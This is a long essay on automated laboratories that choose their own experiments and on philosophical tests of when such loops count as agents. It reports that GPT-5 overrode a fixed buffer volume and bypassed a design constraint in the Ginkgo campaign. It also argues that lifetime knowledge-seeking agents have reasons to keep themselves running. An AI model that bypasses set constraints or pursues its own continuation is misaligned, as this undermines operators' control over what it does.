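A rule that picks the highest-scoring experiment needs a list of experiments to score, and often there are far too many to list. Bengio and colleagues propose training another neural network, the experiment generator, to sample experiments with a probability that increases with their expected information gain. They present this as a way to turn a predictor's probabilities into experimental designs without a reinforcement learning agent.

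Computing the gain exactly for every candidate would be slow, so a further network learns to estimate it from a description of the experiment. Its training data are synthetic:

1. The current generator, in an exploratory version, proposes an experiment e.
2. The Scientist AI samples a theory θ according to the theories' current weights.
3. It samples a result y that the experiment might give if θ were true.
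4. The estimator trains on the logarithm of P(y | θ, e) / P(y | e).

The last quantity measures how much better θ predicted the result than the average over all theories did. Suppose the draw is test 1 and theory A. A success gives log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, and a failure gives log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. Since A gives success a probability of 0.9, the average is 0.53 bits, which matches the expected information gain in the table. Theory B gives the same average by symmetry. The estimator can learn these averages before anyone runs a real experiment, but its scores can only be as good as the theories they are based on.

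How strongly the generator favours high-scoring experiments depends on how steeply the probability of picking an experiment rises with its score. Suppose three experiments score 0.53, 0.30 and 0.10 bits. A generator that samples in proportion to the score picks them 57, 32 and 11 per cent of the time. If it samples in proportion to the fourth power of the score, the shares become 91, 9 and 0.1 per cent, which is close to always picking the best. Engineers control this steepness with a setting called the temperature. Bengio and colleagues note, in a passage on a different use of such samplers, that changing the temperature can help turn them into approximate optimisers.

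The number of poor options also matters. If the experiment worth 0.53 bits competes with 1,000 others worth 0.01 bits each, proportional sampling picks it only 5 per cent of the time. In a large space of mostly uninformative experiments, a sampler that only weakly favours the better ones would waste most of the laboratory's rounds, so whoever runs it has a reason to lower the temperature.

A rule that always takes the highest estimated score tends to pick experiments whose scores are overestimated. Sampling makes the campaign less dependent on any one estimate and keeps the experiments varied, but the campaign still has a direction. Over fifty rounds, a sampler that favours informative experiments will run more of them than chance would, and the difference will be visible in the record. Bengio and colleagues see a similar risk when someone asks the Scientist AI for plans of action, where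 sampling high-probability plans might mimic reward maximisation.

In this design, training moves the selection rule from a visible line of software into the generator's weights. The inference machine that supplies the probabilities remains neutral, so an auditor who examined only that machine would miss the rule.

### When the objective is in the prompt

With a language model, part of the selection rule can be ordinary text. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to discover hidden scientific laws by experimenting on simulators. Its prompt templates have slots for the goal, the type and direction of the objective, the data so far, and a summary of which hypotheses have failed. A user can give the model a different target by filling in the slots differently, without changing the weights or the code.

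The system divides the choice of experiment between two language models and ordinary software. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposes candidate laws in batches of five until new batches stop changing the mix, or until there are 20. A larger model, GPT-4o-mini, reads a summary of them and suggests regions of the experimental space that would help tell them apart. Within those regions, software picks the experiments for which the candidate laws' predictions differ most, measured by the standard deviation of the predictions' logarithms. Once it has enough data, the system refits the leading law to resampled versions of the data. If the refitted versions agree closely, it switches to determining that law's details. Neither language model was trained for the task.

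Kabra and colleagues compared it with other methods on three sets of problems: physical laws, enzyme reactions and networks of genes that switch each other on and off. The scores are the percentage of tasks in which a method recovered the correct form of the law or the exact network:

| | LLM-AutoSciLab | Best other method | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical laws | 67.6 | 24.5 (Bayesian optimisation) | 6.5 |
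| Enzyme reactions | 35.1 | 31.6 (Bayesian experimental design) | 0 |
| Gene networks | 31.1 | 6.7 (GIES, which does not choose experiments) | 0 |

The middle row is the most informative about selection rules. Like LLM-AutoSciLab, the Bayesian competitor picked the experiments on which its candidate laws disagreed most, but it took those laws from a fixed, human-written list. On the easy enzyme tasks it scored 77.8 per cent to LLM-AutoSciLab's 55.6, presumably because the right law was usually on the list. On the hard tasks it recovered none of the laws, while LLM-AutoSciLab recovered 42.9 per cent. Since the two selection rules were so similar, most of this difference probably comes from where each system got its candidate laws. Better evidence for the rule is that performance fell substantially on all three sets when Kabra and colleagues removed it from their own system.

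The figures may somewhat overstate the system's performance. The simulated measurements in the main comparison had no noise. The system also keeps an equation from the middle of a run if it scored clearly better against the true answer, a check that no real laboratory could make.

Disagreement between predictions is a rough substitute for information gain because it ignores noise. Suppose two laws predict 10 and 20 for one experiment, where readings vary by about 50, and 1.0 and 1.5 for another, where readings vary by 0.01. The disagreement rule selects the first experiment because its predictions differ by a larger factor, whereas the information rule selects the second because one reading would distinguish the two laws.

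### Whether seeking information is a goal

In the theory of ideal agents, an agent's only aim can be to learn about its environment. Laurent Orseau introduced such agents, called knowledge-seeking agents, in 2011. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of ideal agents, treats them as a kind of utility agent, which has a utility function from the start and tries to maximise total future utility. A knowledge-seeking agent needs no outside reward because its utility function measures what it learns. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes such agents as having "an intrinsic desire for surprise".

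Surprise and information are different objectives, though. If an instrument returns one of four random readings, equally likely whichever theory is true, its result has 2 bits of entropy, twice as much as the result of test 1, but carries no information about whether A or B is true. An agent that seeks entropy would keep reading the instrument, while one that seeks information would ignore it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) says that Orseau's entropy-seeking agents get distracted by noise in random environments instead of trying to distinguish one environment from another.

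LawZero says in its overview that its own system has no drive to resolve uncertainty. Fornasiere and colleagues define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another, and by that definition the information rule looks surprisingly neutral about both the result and the theory. Test 1 is still worth 0.53 bits if we swap the labels "success" and "failure", or if we swap the two theories. The yield rule is not neutral about the result, because swapping success and failure changes its choice from test 2 to test 1.

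The information rule ranks a world in which someone has run test 1 above a world in which nobody has. It selects test 1 even if that test releases a toxic gas and test 2 does not, unless somebody adds a penalty for the gas. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that informative experiments in the real world can be harmful.

The list of theories also introduces a preference. *AIXIjs* calls knowledge an objective quantity once someone has chosen the class of models and the prior, but that choice affects which experiments the rule selects. If the theories concern how a poison works, the rule will select experiments on the poison. Fornasiere and colleagues say that human questions and interests shape science in practice, and should. The interests of whoever wrote the list likewise shape the selection of experiments.

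How closely this resembles an agent's goal depends partly on how far ahead the rule looks. The agents in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) maximise the information they will receive over a whole lifetime. Such an agent has a reason to keep its instruments working and itself running, because both lead to more information later. A one-step rule values neither. If the rule has a short, fixed list of theories, it also runs out of things to learn, as the two-test campaign does after at most 1 bit. An agent that considers every computable environment has far more to learn. A one-step rule with a short list therefore has a goal only in a weak sense, but looking further ahead or considering more theories would make it more like an agent with a goal.

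The 2025 experiment generator falls between these cases. Bengio and colleagues would train it to favour informative experiments, but they score each experiment for its own information gain, not for what it would make possible later. The 2026 overview describes a different generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments for the estimator to check. The two accounts are compatible if a separate component is trained to favour informative experiments and the overview describes the system without it.

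A user could also add such a drive from outside the estimator, by using its probabilities to compute each experiment's expected information gain. For the two tests, the user would need to ask the estimator five factual questions: how likely theory A is, and how likely each test is to succeed under each theory. A spreadsheet can then calculate the expected gain from each test and select the test with the higher value.

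## What automated laboratories have done with closed loops

Laboratories were running such loops decades before language models existed. *Embodied Science Agents* (2026) dates closed loops for tuning chromatography and reaction conditions to the 1970s and 1980s. These loops used the simplex method. With two settings to tune, the method starts from three recipes, drops the worst and tries its mirror image on the far side of the other two. The rule never changes and the record needs only three entries, but the recipes still tend to improve.

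### From Adam to A-Lab

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes, as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment. Ross King led the Robot Scientist project, which built Adam and described the work in papers of 2004 and 2009, so he is judging his own machine. However, *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives Adam the same credit. Adam stored background knowledge and competing hypotheses in formal logic. It chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Its record was therefore a belief state, and its selection rule favored informative experiments. People chose the subject, which was narrow and already highly structured.

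The project's second robot, Eve, screened compounds for drug discovery and relied less on explicit theories than the first. A learning program used the results so far to pick which compounds to test next. King writes that Eve established the architecture of the modern self-driving laboratory. However, the simplex loops had already used measurements to choose experiments, though with a much simpler rule.

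CAMEO, a materials platform from 2020, used Bayesian active learning, so each physical measurement helped select the next experiment. People set its topic and, according to Ding and colleagues' coding, took part in every step.

Coscientist, which ran on GPT-4, brought language models into these systems in 2023. When a user gave it a chemistry task, it searched the internet and technical documentation, wrote code and ran reactions on automated equipment, including palladium-catalysed cross-couplings, which join two carbon fragments. According to *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), feedback helped it interpret measurements or repair its own code. King describes its ability to revise as bounded and focused on execution and validation. This falls well short of a long campaign in which each result redirects the search. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, likewise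 conclude that self-driving laboratories have shown "bounded feasibility" but not reliability without supervision.

A-Lab, also from 2023, synthesised inorganic materials. It drew on computed predictions and the published literature, made the materials with robots, and used the outcomes to choose later attempts. Its team reported making dozens of compounds, but other scientists disputed how the system had identified its products. A powder can contain several crystalline phases, and software has to infer from a measurement which ones are present. If the software infers the wrong phase, the system can record a failed synthesis as a success and use that false result to choose the next experiment.

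A loop receives only the analysis software's interpretation of a measurement. That interpretation can be wrong even if, as King writes, "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world does not try to deceive an experimenter. Li likewise concludes from the A-Lab controversy that contact with the physical world doesn't remove the risk of misreading it.

### GPT-5 and 480 plates of protein mixtures

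In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published the results of a much larger campaign. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston, where robots carry out experiments that users specify through software. The goal was to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method produces proteins in a mixture of cell contents and chemicals, without living cells. The test protein glows, so an instrument can measure the light to estimate how much protein each mixture has made.

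People set the objective, which was the lowest cost per gram of protein. Each step of the campaign then went like this:

1. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held 78 different mixtures in four copies, along with standards and controls.
2. Software checked the designs, and a ranking method selected which of the valid ones to run.
3. Other software turned the selected designs into instructions for the robots, which dispensed the liquids, incubated the plates, usually for 20 hours, and measured the light.
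4. The protein yields went back to GPT-5 in a data file, and it interpreted them and designed the next plates.

The campaign ran for six months in six steps, numbered 0 to 5. For Step 0, GPT-5 had no results or example mixtures and relied on what it had learned in training. The main series had 480 plates and, according to Smith and colleagues, 29,527 distinct mixtures. Their counts for the individual steps add up to 28,008, and they don't explain the difference. For all the work combined, they report over 580 plates, 36,000 mixtures and almost 150,000 data points. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives these larger figures for the six steps alone.

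The loop adapted less often than the number of mixtures might suggest. Each step was a large batch, so results passed from one step to the next only five times. The crystal-threshold search described earlier adapted more often with ten tests.

### The schema, the staff's protocols and two flawed plates

The software check used a schema, a machine-readable description of what a valid design must contain. Smith and colleagues wrote it with Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. The schema fixed the plate layout, the controls and the number of copies, and it checked that each reagent was on the stock list and each volume was within the permitted range. GPT-5 generated twice as many designs as the campaign needed because some failed the check. The schema tested only whether the robots could run a plate. The later section on human review discusses whether they should run it.

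Ginkgo's staff, not GPT-5, wrote all the protocols that controlled the instruments. Smith and colleagues chose this arrangement so that the model would explore mixtures instead of debugging robot code. It also limited the model's actions, because the model could change what went into a well but not what the machines did with the plate.

Two flawed plates still got through. In one, GPT-5 tried to override the fixed 2-microlitre volume of a base buffer to make room for more of other reagents. The design was meant to stay within the limit of 20 microlitres per reaction, but the real reactions exceeded it. Smith and colleagues then changed the schema to block such overrides. In the other plate, GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. Every well ended up with glucose and ribose as its only optional ingredients, and no protein formed.

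Smith and colleagues treat both plates as hallucinations and put the hallucination rate at under 1 per cent. The label fits the conversion error better than the buffer override, which bypassed a constraint to make room for useful ingredients. The rate covers only plates that the robots ran and excludes every design that the schema rejected, so it reflects GPT-5 and the schema together more than GPT-5 alone.

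### Three ways of ranking designs

In Steps 0 to 2, a second language model, told to act as a principal investigator (the head of a research group), criticised each design and its justification. In Steps 3 and 4, designs were chosen at random from the valid ones. In Step 5, Smith and colleagues graded GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric that human experts had written to encourage thorough analysis and varied mixtures.

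The critic's scores were not obviously useful. It had rated some of the designs behind the best mixtures highly and others poorly, and costs kept falling even when nobody scored the designs. Smith and colleagues say they could not determine whether the scores tracked quality. The rubric is also hard to judge, because they used it in only one step and ran no other method alongside it.

In Steps 3 and 4, the visible selection rule picked valid designs at random, so it probably did little to steer the experiments. GPT-5 had already aimed those designs at low cost, because that was its assigned objective. Someone who inspected only the ranking code would have seen the random draw but not that objective.

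### The notebook and the people who read it

GPT-5 also wrote notebook entries in which it analysed the data, noted confusing results and formed new hypotheses. In an early entry, it identified the variation between copies of the same mixture, which exceeded 40 per cent, as a problem. In response, staff diluted some reagent stocks so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others so that they would not form solids. The typical variation on a plate fell to 17 per cent.

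In many entries, GPT-5 suggested reagents that were not on the list. It made so many suggestions that the researchers asked it to rank them. They then bought the ones they could find and made them available in Step 2 or Step 3. Several of the more than 20 additions ended up in the best mixtures. GPT-5 could not order chemicals, but its notes led people to expand the set of experiments it could choose from. A diagram that shows only measurements returning to the model would leave out this influence.

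People also made changes that didn't come from the notebook. The table sets these beside the size of each step:

| Step | Plates | Distinct mixtures | Ranking | Main changes by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Model as critic | Improved reagent stocks |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Model as critic | Returned the Step 0 results |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Model as critic | Added new reagents |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Random | New DNA template and lysate preparation; internet access, a computer and analysis software; published research; more detailed data |
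| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Random | Kept a similar approach |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Rubric | Changed the ranking method |

Before Step 3, staff improved how they prepared the lysate, the liquid from broken-up cells that contains the protein-making machinery. They also switched to a different DNA template to encode the protein, and gave GPT-5 a 2025 preprint by Olsen and colleagues that described the best mixture then known. Performance jumped in Step 3, but nobody can tell how much each change contributed because they were all made together.

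But before GPT-5 received the preprint, it had already recommended several ingredients that were important to Olsen and colleagues' savings, including ribose and cheaper building blocks for RNA, so it had not simply copied the preprint.

Two other comparisons are more informative about the loop itself. Step 1 found cheaper mixtures than Step 0 with similar yields, although it tried fewer than a quarter as many, so extra attempts don't explain the improvement. Step 4 followed roughly the same procedure as Step 3 and achieved lower costs and higher yields, but it also tried about a third more mixtures. Both results are consistent with the view that returned results helped. A parallel run with the results withheld, like the gene-screen controls described earlier, would be better evidence, but Smith and colleagues report no such run.

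### Where the 40 per cent came from

The best mixture made protein at $422 per gram, 40 per cent less than the $698 for Olsen and colleagues' mixture. It also produced 27 per cent more protein, 3.04 grams per litre instead of 2.39, which accounts for a large part of the saving. Multiplying cost per gram by yield gives about $1,283 per litre for the new mixture and $1,668 for the old one, so the mixture itself became about 23 per cent cheaper.

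Most of that 23 per cent seems to come from amounts that GPT-5 did not choose. Lysate and DNA made up over 90 per cent of the old mixture's cost. The campaign's standard protocol set the lysate at 25 per cent of the volume and the DNA at 5 nanomolar, while Olsen and colleagues had used 30 per cent and about 8.7 nanomolar. All the other ingredients in the old mixture together cost less than $168 per litre, so removing them could not have saved $393. GPT-5 controlled most of the remaining volume, and it found combinations there that gave more protein with less of the expensive material. That gain also depended partly on the better lysate and DNA that people supplied.

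The $422 figure also comes from outside the automated loop. Staff ran the best mixtures by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, which let in more oxygen than the small wells and usually give much higher yields. In the wells, the $422 mixture made only 0.29 grams per litre, compared with an estimated 0.25 for Olsen and colleagues' mixture. Another new mixture did well in both formats, costing $430 per gram in tubes and making 0.72 grams per litre in wells, though with a standard deviation of 0.38. The figures for the older mixture come from Olsen and colleagues' publication, because Smith and colleagues didn't rerun it alongside their own.

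When they tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, six reached amounts that were visible in a standard laboratory test. The study's limitations, according to OpenAI, include its reliance on one protein and one type of cell-free system, and its need for people to improve protocols and handle reagents. All the authors are current or former employees of the two companies, which paid for the work.

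The campaign is probably an example of a frozen model in a closed loop, but Smith and colleagues do not state whether GPT-5's weights stayed fixed. Their description fits a frozen model, because the results came back as files and they mention no retraining between steps. But they also write that the laboratory produced enough data to support reinforcement learning, which would change the weights.

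### Other loops from 2026

In September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced a new version of Eve that uses language models and automated reasoning (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*). A program searched about 60,000 structured facts about yeast for logical rules. Combining these rules with chemical measurements of the cells produced 1,933 candidate hypotheses about 16 amino acids. The researchers selected hypotheses about five of the amino acids. A language model then designed experiments to test these hypotheses and wrote instructions for the equipment.

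*Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that adding arginine made caffeine inhibit the yeast's growth more strongly and that aminoadipate partly protected the yeast from formic acid. The planner was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, according to Darth Sahara's Russian news report *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026). A loop can evidently work without the newest model if other software supplies the hypotheses.

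Some of the new loops use no language model. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, a platform from North Carolina State University and Brown University that ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanomaterials brighter. Each reaction took place in a small flowing droplet, and an algorithm used its optical properties to adjust the ingredients, temperature and reaction time for a later reaction.

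In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a language model sets up and supervises the campaign while ordinary Bayesian optimisation picks the experiments. The software keeps a persistent record of the optimisation and returns control to the language model only when a problem needs interpreting or the plan needs revising. In a five-day chemistry campaign, the yield rose from 30 to 59 per cent over 23 experiments. In another campaign, the system detected and corrected a measurement failure partway through, but finished just outside its target.

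The loop with the least human involvement had a very simple task. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes a robot that mixes dyes until the light they absorb matches a target. Without human intervention, it completed six campaigns of 48 rounds each, which together took more than 24 hours. A commercial language model reached the targets in fewer rounds than Bayesian optimisation. Six campaigns are too few to show that language models are generally better, but they do show that a laboratory can replace one method of choosing experiments with the other without changing the rest of the loop.

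The division of work in these loops varied a good deal:

| Loop | What people did | What chose the experiments | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Set the objective; wrote the protocols; changed materials and tools between steps; loaded the robots | GPT-5, followed by the schema and ranking | Protein yields, and from Step 3 also raw readings and equipment errors |
| Yeast laboratory | Set the boundaries; selected five amino acids; prepared solutions; moved some plates; checked plans for safety | Logic programs for the hypotheses, GPT-4o for the experiments | Growth and chemical profiles of the cells |
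| PoLARIS | Set the starting materials and the property to improve | An optimisation algorithm | Optical properties |
| Óptima | Set the scientific objective | Bayesian optimisation under a language model's supervision | Measurements and the saved state of the campaign |
| Dye mixing | Set up the task; did nothing during a campaign | Bayesian optimisation or a language model | Light absorption |

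People set the objective in every case. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) likewise found that people had specified the problem, supplied the data and defined success in the prominent AI discoveries they examined. On King's scale of autonomy, which runs from 0 to 5, a level 3 system chooses and runs experiments within limits that people have set. The dye loop fits that level well. The Ginkgo campaign fits it within a single step, but over six months it looks more like level 2, where people intervene repeatedly.

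Laboratories that run around the clock can still depend on people, as Sisson (2026) reports for *Scientific American* in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*. Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that closed loops in biomedicine are still often anecdotal. She envisages scientists choosing which experiments to pursue, a choice most of the loops in the table leave to software, while AI keeps the record and reviews hypotheses against it.

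### One validated loop out of nine

An August 2026 survey by Ding and colleagues suggests that closed loops with outside validation are rare. They examined 24 working research systems and found nine with a closed loop, meaning that results affect the next step. They judged that only one of the nine, CAMEO, had outside validation. They classed seven as "mechanical", meaning that an internal score, a benchmark or an automated reviewer triggered the next step. These seven include LLM-AutoSciLab, the law-finding system from the previous section. The developers of the ninth, Claw AI Lab, claimed a closed loop, but the released material did not show how the feedback worked.

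Ding and colleagues searched mainly for AI systems that do computational research, because outsiders can inspect the code. They added CAMEO by hand, as a contrast from before language models. Without CAMEO, the result would have been none out of eight. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the survey that only one laboratory has ever let physical results guide its experiments.

Ding and colleagues also use two different criteria for a validated loop. In one place, they require the loop to revise a scientific hypothesis against an outside check, such as a physical measurement. But they count CAMEO because it uses a physical measurement to select the next experiment. The dye loop meets the second criterion, since each measured colour affects the next mixture, but it has no scientific hypothesis to revise. Adam meets both. GPT-5's campaign meets the second and perhaps the first, because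 the model wrote and updated hypotheses in its notebook, though Smith and colleagues did not test whether those hypotheses improved its designs.

If selection by physical measurement is enough, there are many more examples. *Molecular LLM Agents* names four laboratory systems in which observed results determine later experiments: LLM-RDF, Robotic ChemAgents, the Mobile Robotic Chemist and A-Lab. PoLARIS and the dye loop would also count.

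Ding and colleagues have good reason not to count some systems as validated loops. ChatBattery, which proposes battery materials, had its final candidate synthesised in a real laboratory, but the experiment came at the end and did not guide the search. A successful final test can show that a candidate works without showing that the system learned from experiments.

The autonomy labels are rough. A second person independently coded ten of the systems and agreed with the first coder on the level of autonomy for only five. The second coder had read only the abstracts, so two careful readers might agree more often. Ding and colleagues also treat the levels as coarse. CAMEO is an awkward example of autonomy, since their table lists human involvement at every step.

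A-Lab shows a further difficulty with treating physical measurement as an outside check. Its instruments measured real materials, but the system interpreted the measurements using its own analysis. If that analysis was wrong, the loop was checking itself in much the same way as the seven mechanical loops. An independent check would need someone else to identify the materials, or at least a method that the loop does not control.

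## When the whole loop counts as an agent

The dye-mixing robot completed its campaigns without anyone intervening, but whether that makes the loop an agent depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues break agency into three components, but this doesn't provide a test for whether a particular system is an agent. Other researchers have proposed such tests, and a loop with only two options is enough to compare them.

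Suppose a laboratory can run a reaction in ethanol, with a yield of 60 per cent, or in toluene, with a yield of 30. The predictor is frozen and memoryless. If the record has results for a solvent, the predictor forecasts their average yield. If not, it forecasts 50 per cent for ethanol and 45 for toluene, perhaps because of its training data. The selection rule picks the solvent with the higher forecast, or ethanol if they tie.

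Now reverse the chemistry, so that ethanol gives 30 and toluene 60, and run the campaign again with the same weights, rule and question. Over 20 rounds, the choices and average yields are:

| | Ethanol is better | Toluene is better |
|---|---|---|
| Results returned | Ethanol 20 times (60%) | Ethanol once, toluene 19 times (58.5%) |
| Results withheld | Ethanol 20 times (60%) | Ethanol 20 times (30%) |

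A reversal test checks whether a system's actions change when we change which action leads to which outcome. A single call to the predictor fails because the same record produces the same answer whether or not the chemistry has been reversed. The whole loop passes if and only if the experimental results are returned to the predictor.

The loop also takes longer to adapt if the chemistry reverses later. If it reverses after round 10, the record already holds ten ethanol yields of 60, and ethanol's average doesn't fall below toluene's 45 until round 22, so a 20-round campaign would end before the loop adapted.

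### Describing the loop by its goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want, and assuming it will act accordingly. The alternative is to predict its behaviour from its physical workings. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises Dennett as holding that no observer-independent fact settles whether something is a goal-directed agent, and that describing it as one can only work more or less well.

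You can guess the predictor's forecast in a single call by attributing beliefs to it based on its evidence, and adding a desire for high yields doesn't improve the guess. Attributing that desire to the whole loop is useful, because someone who knows nothing about the predictor's initial forecasts can then predict that the loop will settle on the better solvent under either chemistry.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a probability. A device, in their terms, is a system described directly by a rule from its history of inputs and outputs to its next output. An agent is a system described by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, then:

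P(agent | history) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the average probability that the goal descriptions gave to the observed choices, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The device description fitted better when the triangle ran in circles or followed walls, and the agent description fitted better when it went straight to a balloon. The triangle was still classified as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so a system can search inefficiently and still count as an agent.

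Their formulas can be adapted to the solvent example. The device description must fit a separate response to each situation: the start of a campaign, a yield of 60 from ethanol, a yield of 30 from ethanol, and a yield of 60 from toluene. If the loop makes the same choice all n times that a situation occurs, the formula gives those choices a probability of 1/(n + 1). For both campaigns together, M_d is 1/3 × 1/20 × 1/2 × 1/19, or 1/2,280. A single goal, high yield, accounts for all 40 choices, so M_g is 1/41. The probability that the loop is an agent is therefore 98 per cent. For a single call it is 50 per cent, because both descriptions give one choice a probability of 1/2. It is also 50 per cent if the predictor doesn't receive the results, because every choice then occurs in the same situation.

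The 98 per cent probability depends on the observer's assumptions. The calculation leaves the predictor's initial forecasts out of the length of the goal description. If we add six bits for them, M_g falls by a factor of 64 and the probability drops to 46 per cent. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call their definition relative.

A frozen function can also fit the intentional stance well. For example, the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays at a high level even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. The board plays much the same role as the laboratory's record, carrying the effects of earlier moves into the next call to the network.

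### Acting differently if actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper contrasts agents with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow well, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A mouse that goes right to find cheese would start going left if you moved the cheese to the left and gave the mouse a chance to learn the new position.

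In simplified form, the test has three steps:

1. Name a choice and an outcome.
2. Change how the outcome depends on the choice, give the system time to learn this, and check whether the choice it settles on changes.
3. Remove the choice's effects, and check that it no longer responds to changes in the outcome.

The third step separates steering from tracking. A weather forecast only tracks the climate, since it would change with the climate even if nobody acted on the forecast.

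The solvent loop passes the second step if its results come back. For the third step, suppose the robot fills every vessel from the same bottle, whatever the loop requests. If that bottle gives a yield of 60, the loop keeps requesting ethanol. If it gives 30, the loop requests toluene once, gets 30 again, then returns to ethanol and stays with it. The loop passes the third step because it settles on ethanol in both cases.

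A single call fails the second step. It would pass if we counted training as part of the system, because a predictor trained on data from the reversed chemistry would make different forecasts. But it would then fail the third step, because those forecasts would differ even if no laboratory used them. This assumes that training gives no feedback about the effects of predictions, a property that Fornasiere and colleagues call consequence invariance. If a developer instead trained the model by rewarding it for high yields, the model and its training process together could pass all three steps.

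### Scoring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaced the yes-or-no answer with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better you can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

To calculate it, first write the goal as a utility function U. Then, for every level of competence, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. For a single decision in situation s, this behaviour chooses option d with a probability proportional to exp(β · E[U | d, s]). A β of zero means random choice, and a higher β means more reliable pursuit of the goal. Finally, find the β that best predicts the real choices, and compare its predictions with random guessing:

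MEG = max over β of E[Σ_t (ln π_β(d_t | s_t) − ln(1/n_t))]

Here π_β is the behaviour for a given β, and n_t is the number of options in round t. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

Suppose the two solvent chemistries are equally likely. In round 1, the record gives no reason to prefer either solvent, so the loop's choice adds nothing to the score. In each of the other 19 rounds, the loop uses the record to pick the better solvent, which adds 0.69. The total is 13.2. If the results don't come back, neither solvent is ever better on average, and the score is zero.

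A single call scores 0.69 if its record identifies the better solvent and the laboratory acts on its answer. If nobody acts on the answer, the call scores zero, because MEG is zero for any outcome the choices can't affect. A loop that always picked the worse solvent after round 1 would also score 13.2, since β can be negative.

The score depends heavily on which outcome you measure. A loop that consistently seeks information could score close to zero when the measured outcome is yield. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of evidence, and warn that a low score doesn't prove a system has no goal. Computing MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment, which is slow and expensive in a real laboratory but would be easier in a simulator.

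### Whether a changing record is a changing policy

The predictor alone fails Kenton and colleagues' test because it gets no feedback on its effects, though even one informed call gets a small score on MEG. Whether the whole loop is an agent is more disputed, because the function that maps records to experiments never changes.

Kenton and colleagues write that a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen is generally not an agent. It would adapt only if it were retrained, so they count the training process as the agent. By this reasoning, the solvent loop isn't an agent either, because it applies the same function throughout.

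But an appendix to their paper treats a very similar system, a bandit algorithm, differently. The algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts, as GPT-4 did with the five buttons. Kenton and colleagues count its policy in round 2 as dependent on its choice and reward in round 1, and their method then identifies the choice as a decision and the reward as its goal. A bandit algorithm's code can be as fixed as a frozen predictor's weights, so adapting through the record of past choices and rewards must count as adaptation.

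The two verdicts are compatible if "policy" means the rule for choosing within one round, after the record is filled in. In the solvent loop, that rule is "use ethanol" in round 1 and may become "use toluene" in round 2. A frozen policy fails if its input omits the results it would need to adapt.

The bandit reading seems better because a chemist who remembers her results and a frozen function that reads them from a list can run the same series of experiments. Without that reading, whether something counts as an agent would depend on where the results are stored.

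The other approaches handle the record more easily. Orseau and colleagues allow both devices and agents to depend on the whole history, so they don't need to decide whether the policy changed. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a definition based on whether a machine's internal state can be interpreted as beliefs about something hidden, regardless of how the machine came about. A memoryless predictor carries no such state between calls, but a machine defined to include the record does.

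MacDermott and colleagues object to having to separate ordinary variables, such as a choice, from "mechanism" variables, such as the rule behind the choice, as Kenton and colleagues do. Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes something a mechanism, and their method finds an agent in a model of the mouse that labels the mechanisms but not in an essentially identical model without the labels.

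### A thermostat, a bandit and the person who set the objective

One objection is that these tests are too easy to pass, since they can classify harmless things as agents. A thermostat is the simplest artefact to which Dennett would apply the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues place it on a "knife edge" because describing it as a mechanism is about as simple as describing it as pursuing a goal.

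The reversal test is stricter about thermostats. If you rewire a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room gets cold. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone isn't an agent, but that it is one when combined with its designers, who would have built it differently for a cooling device.

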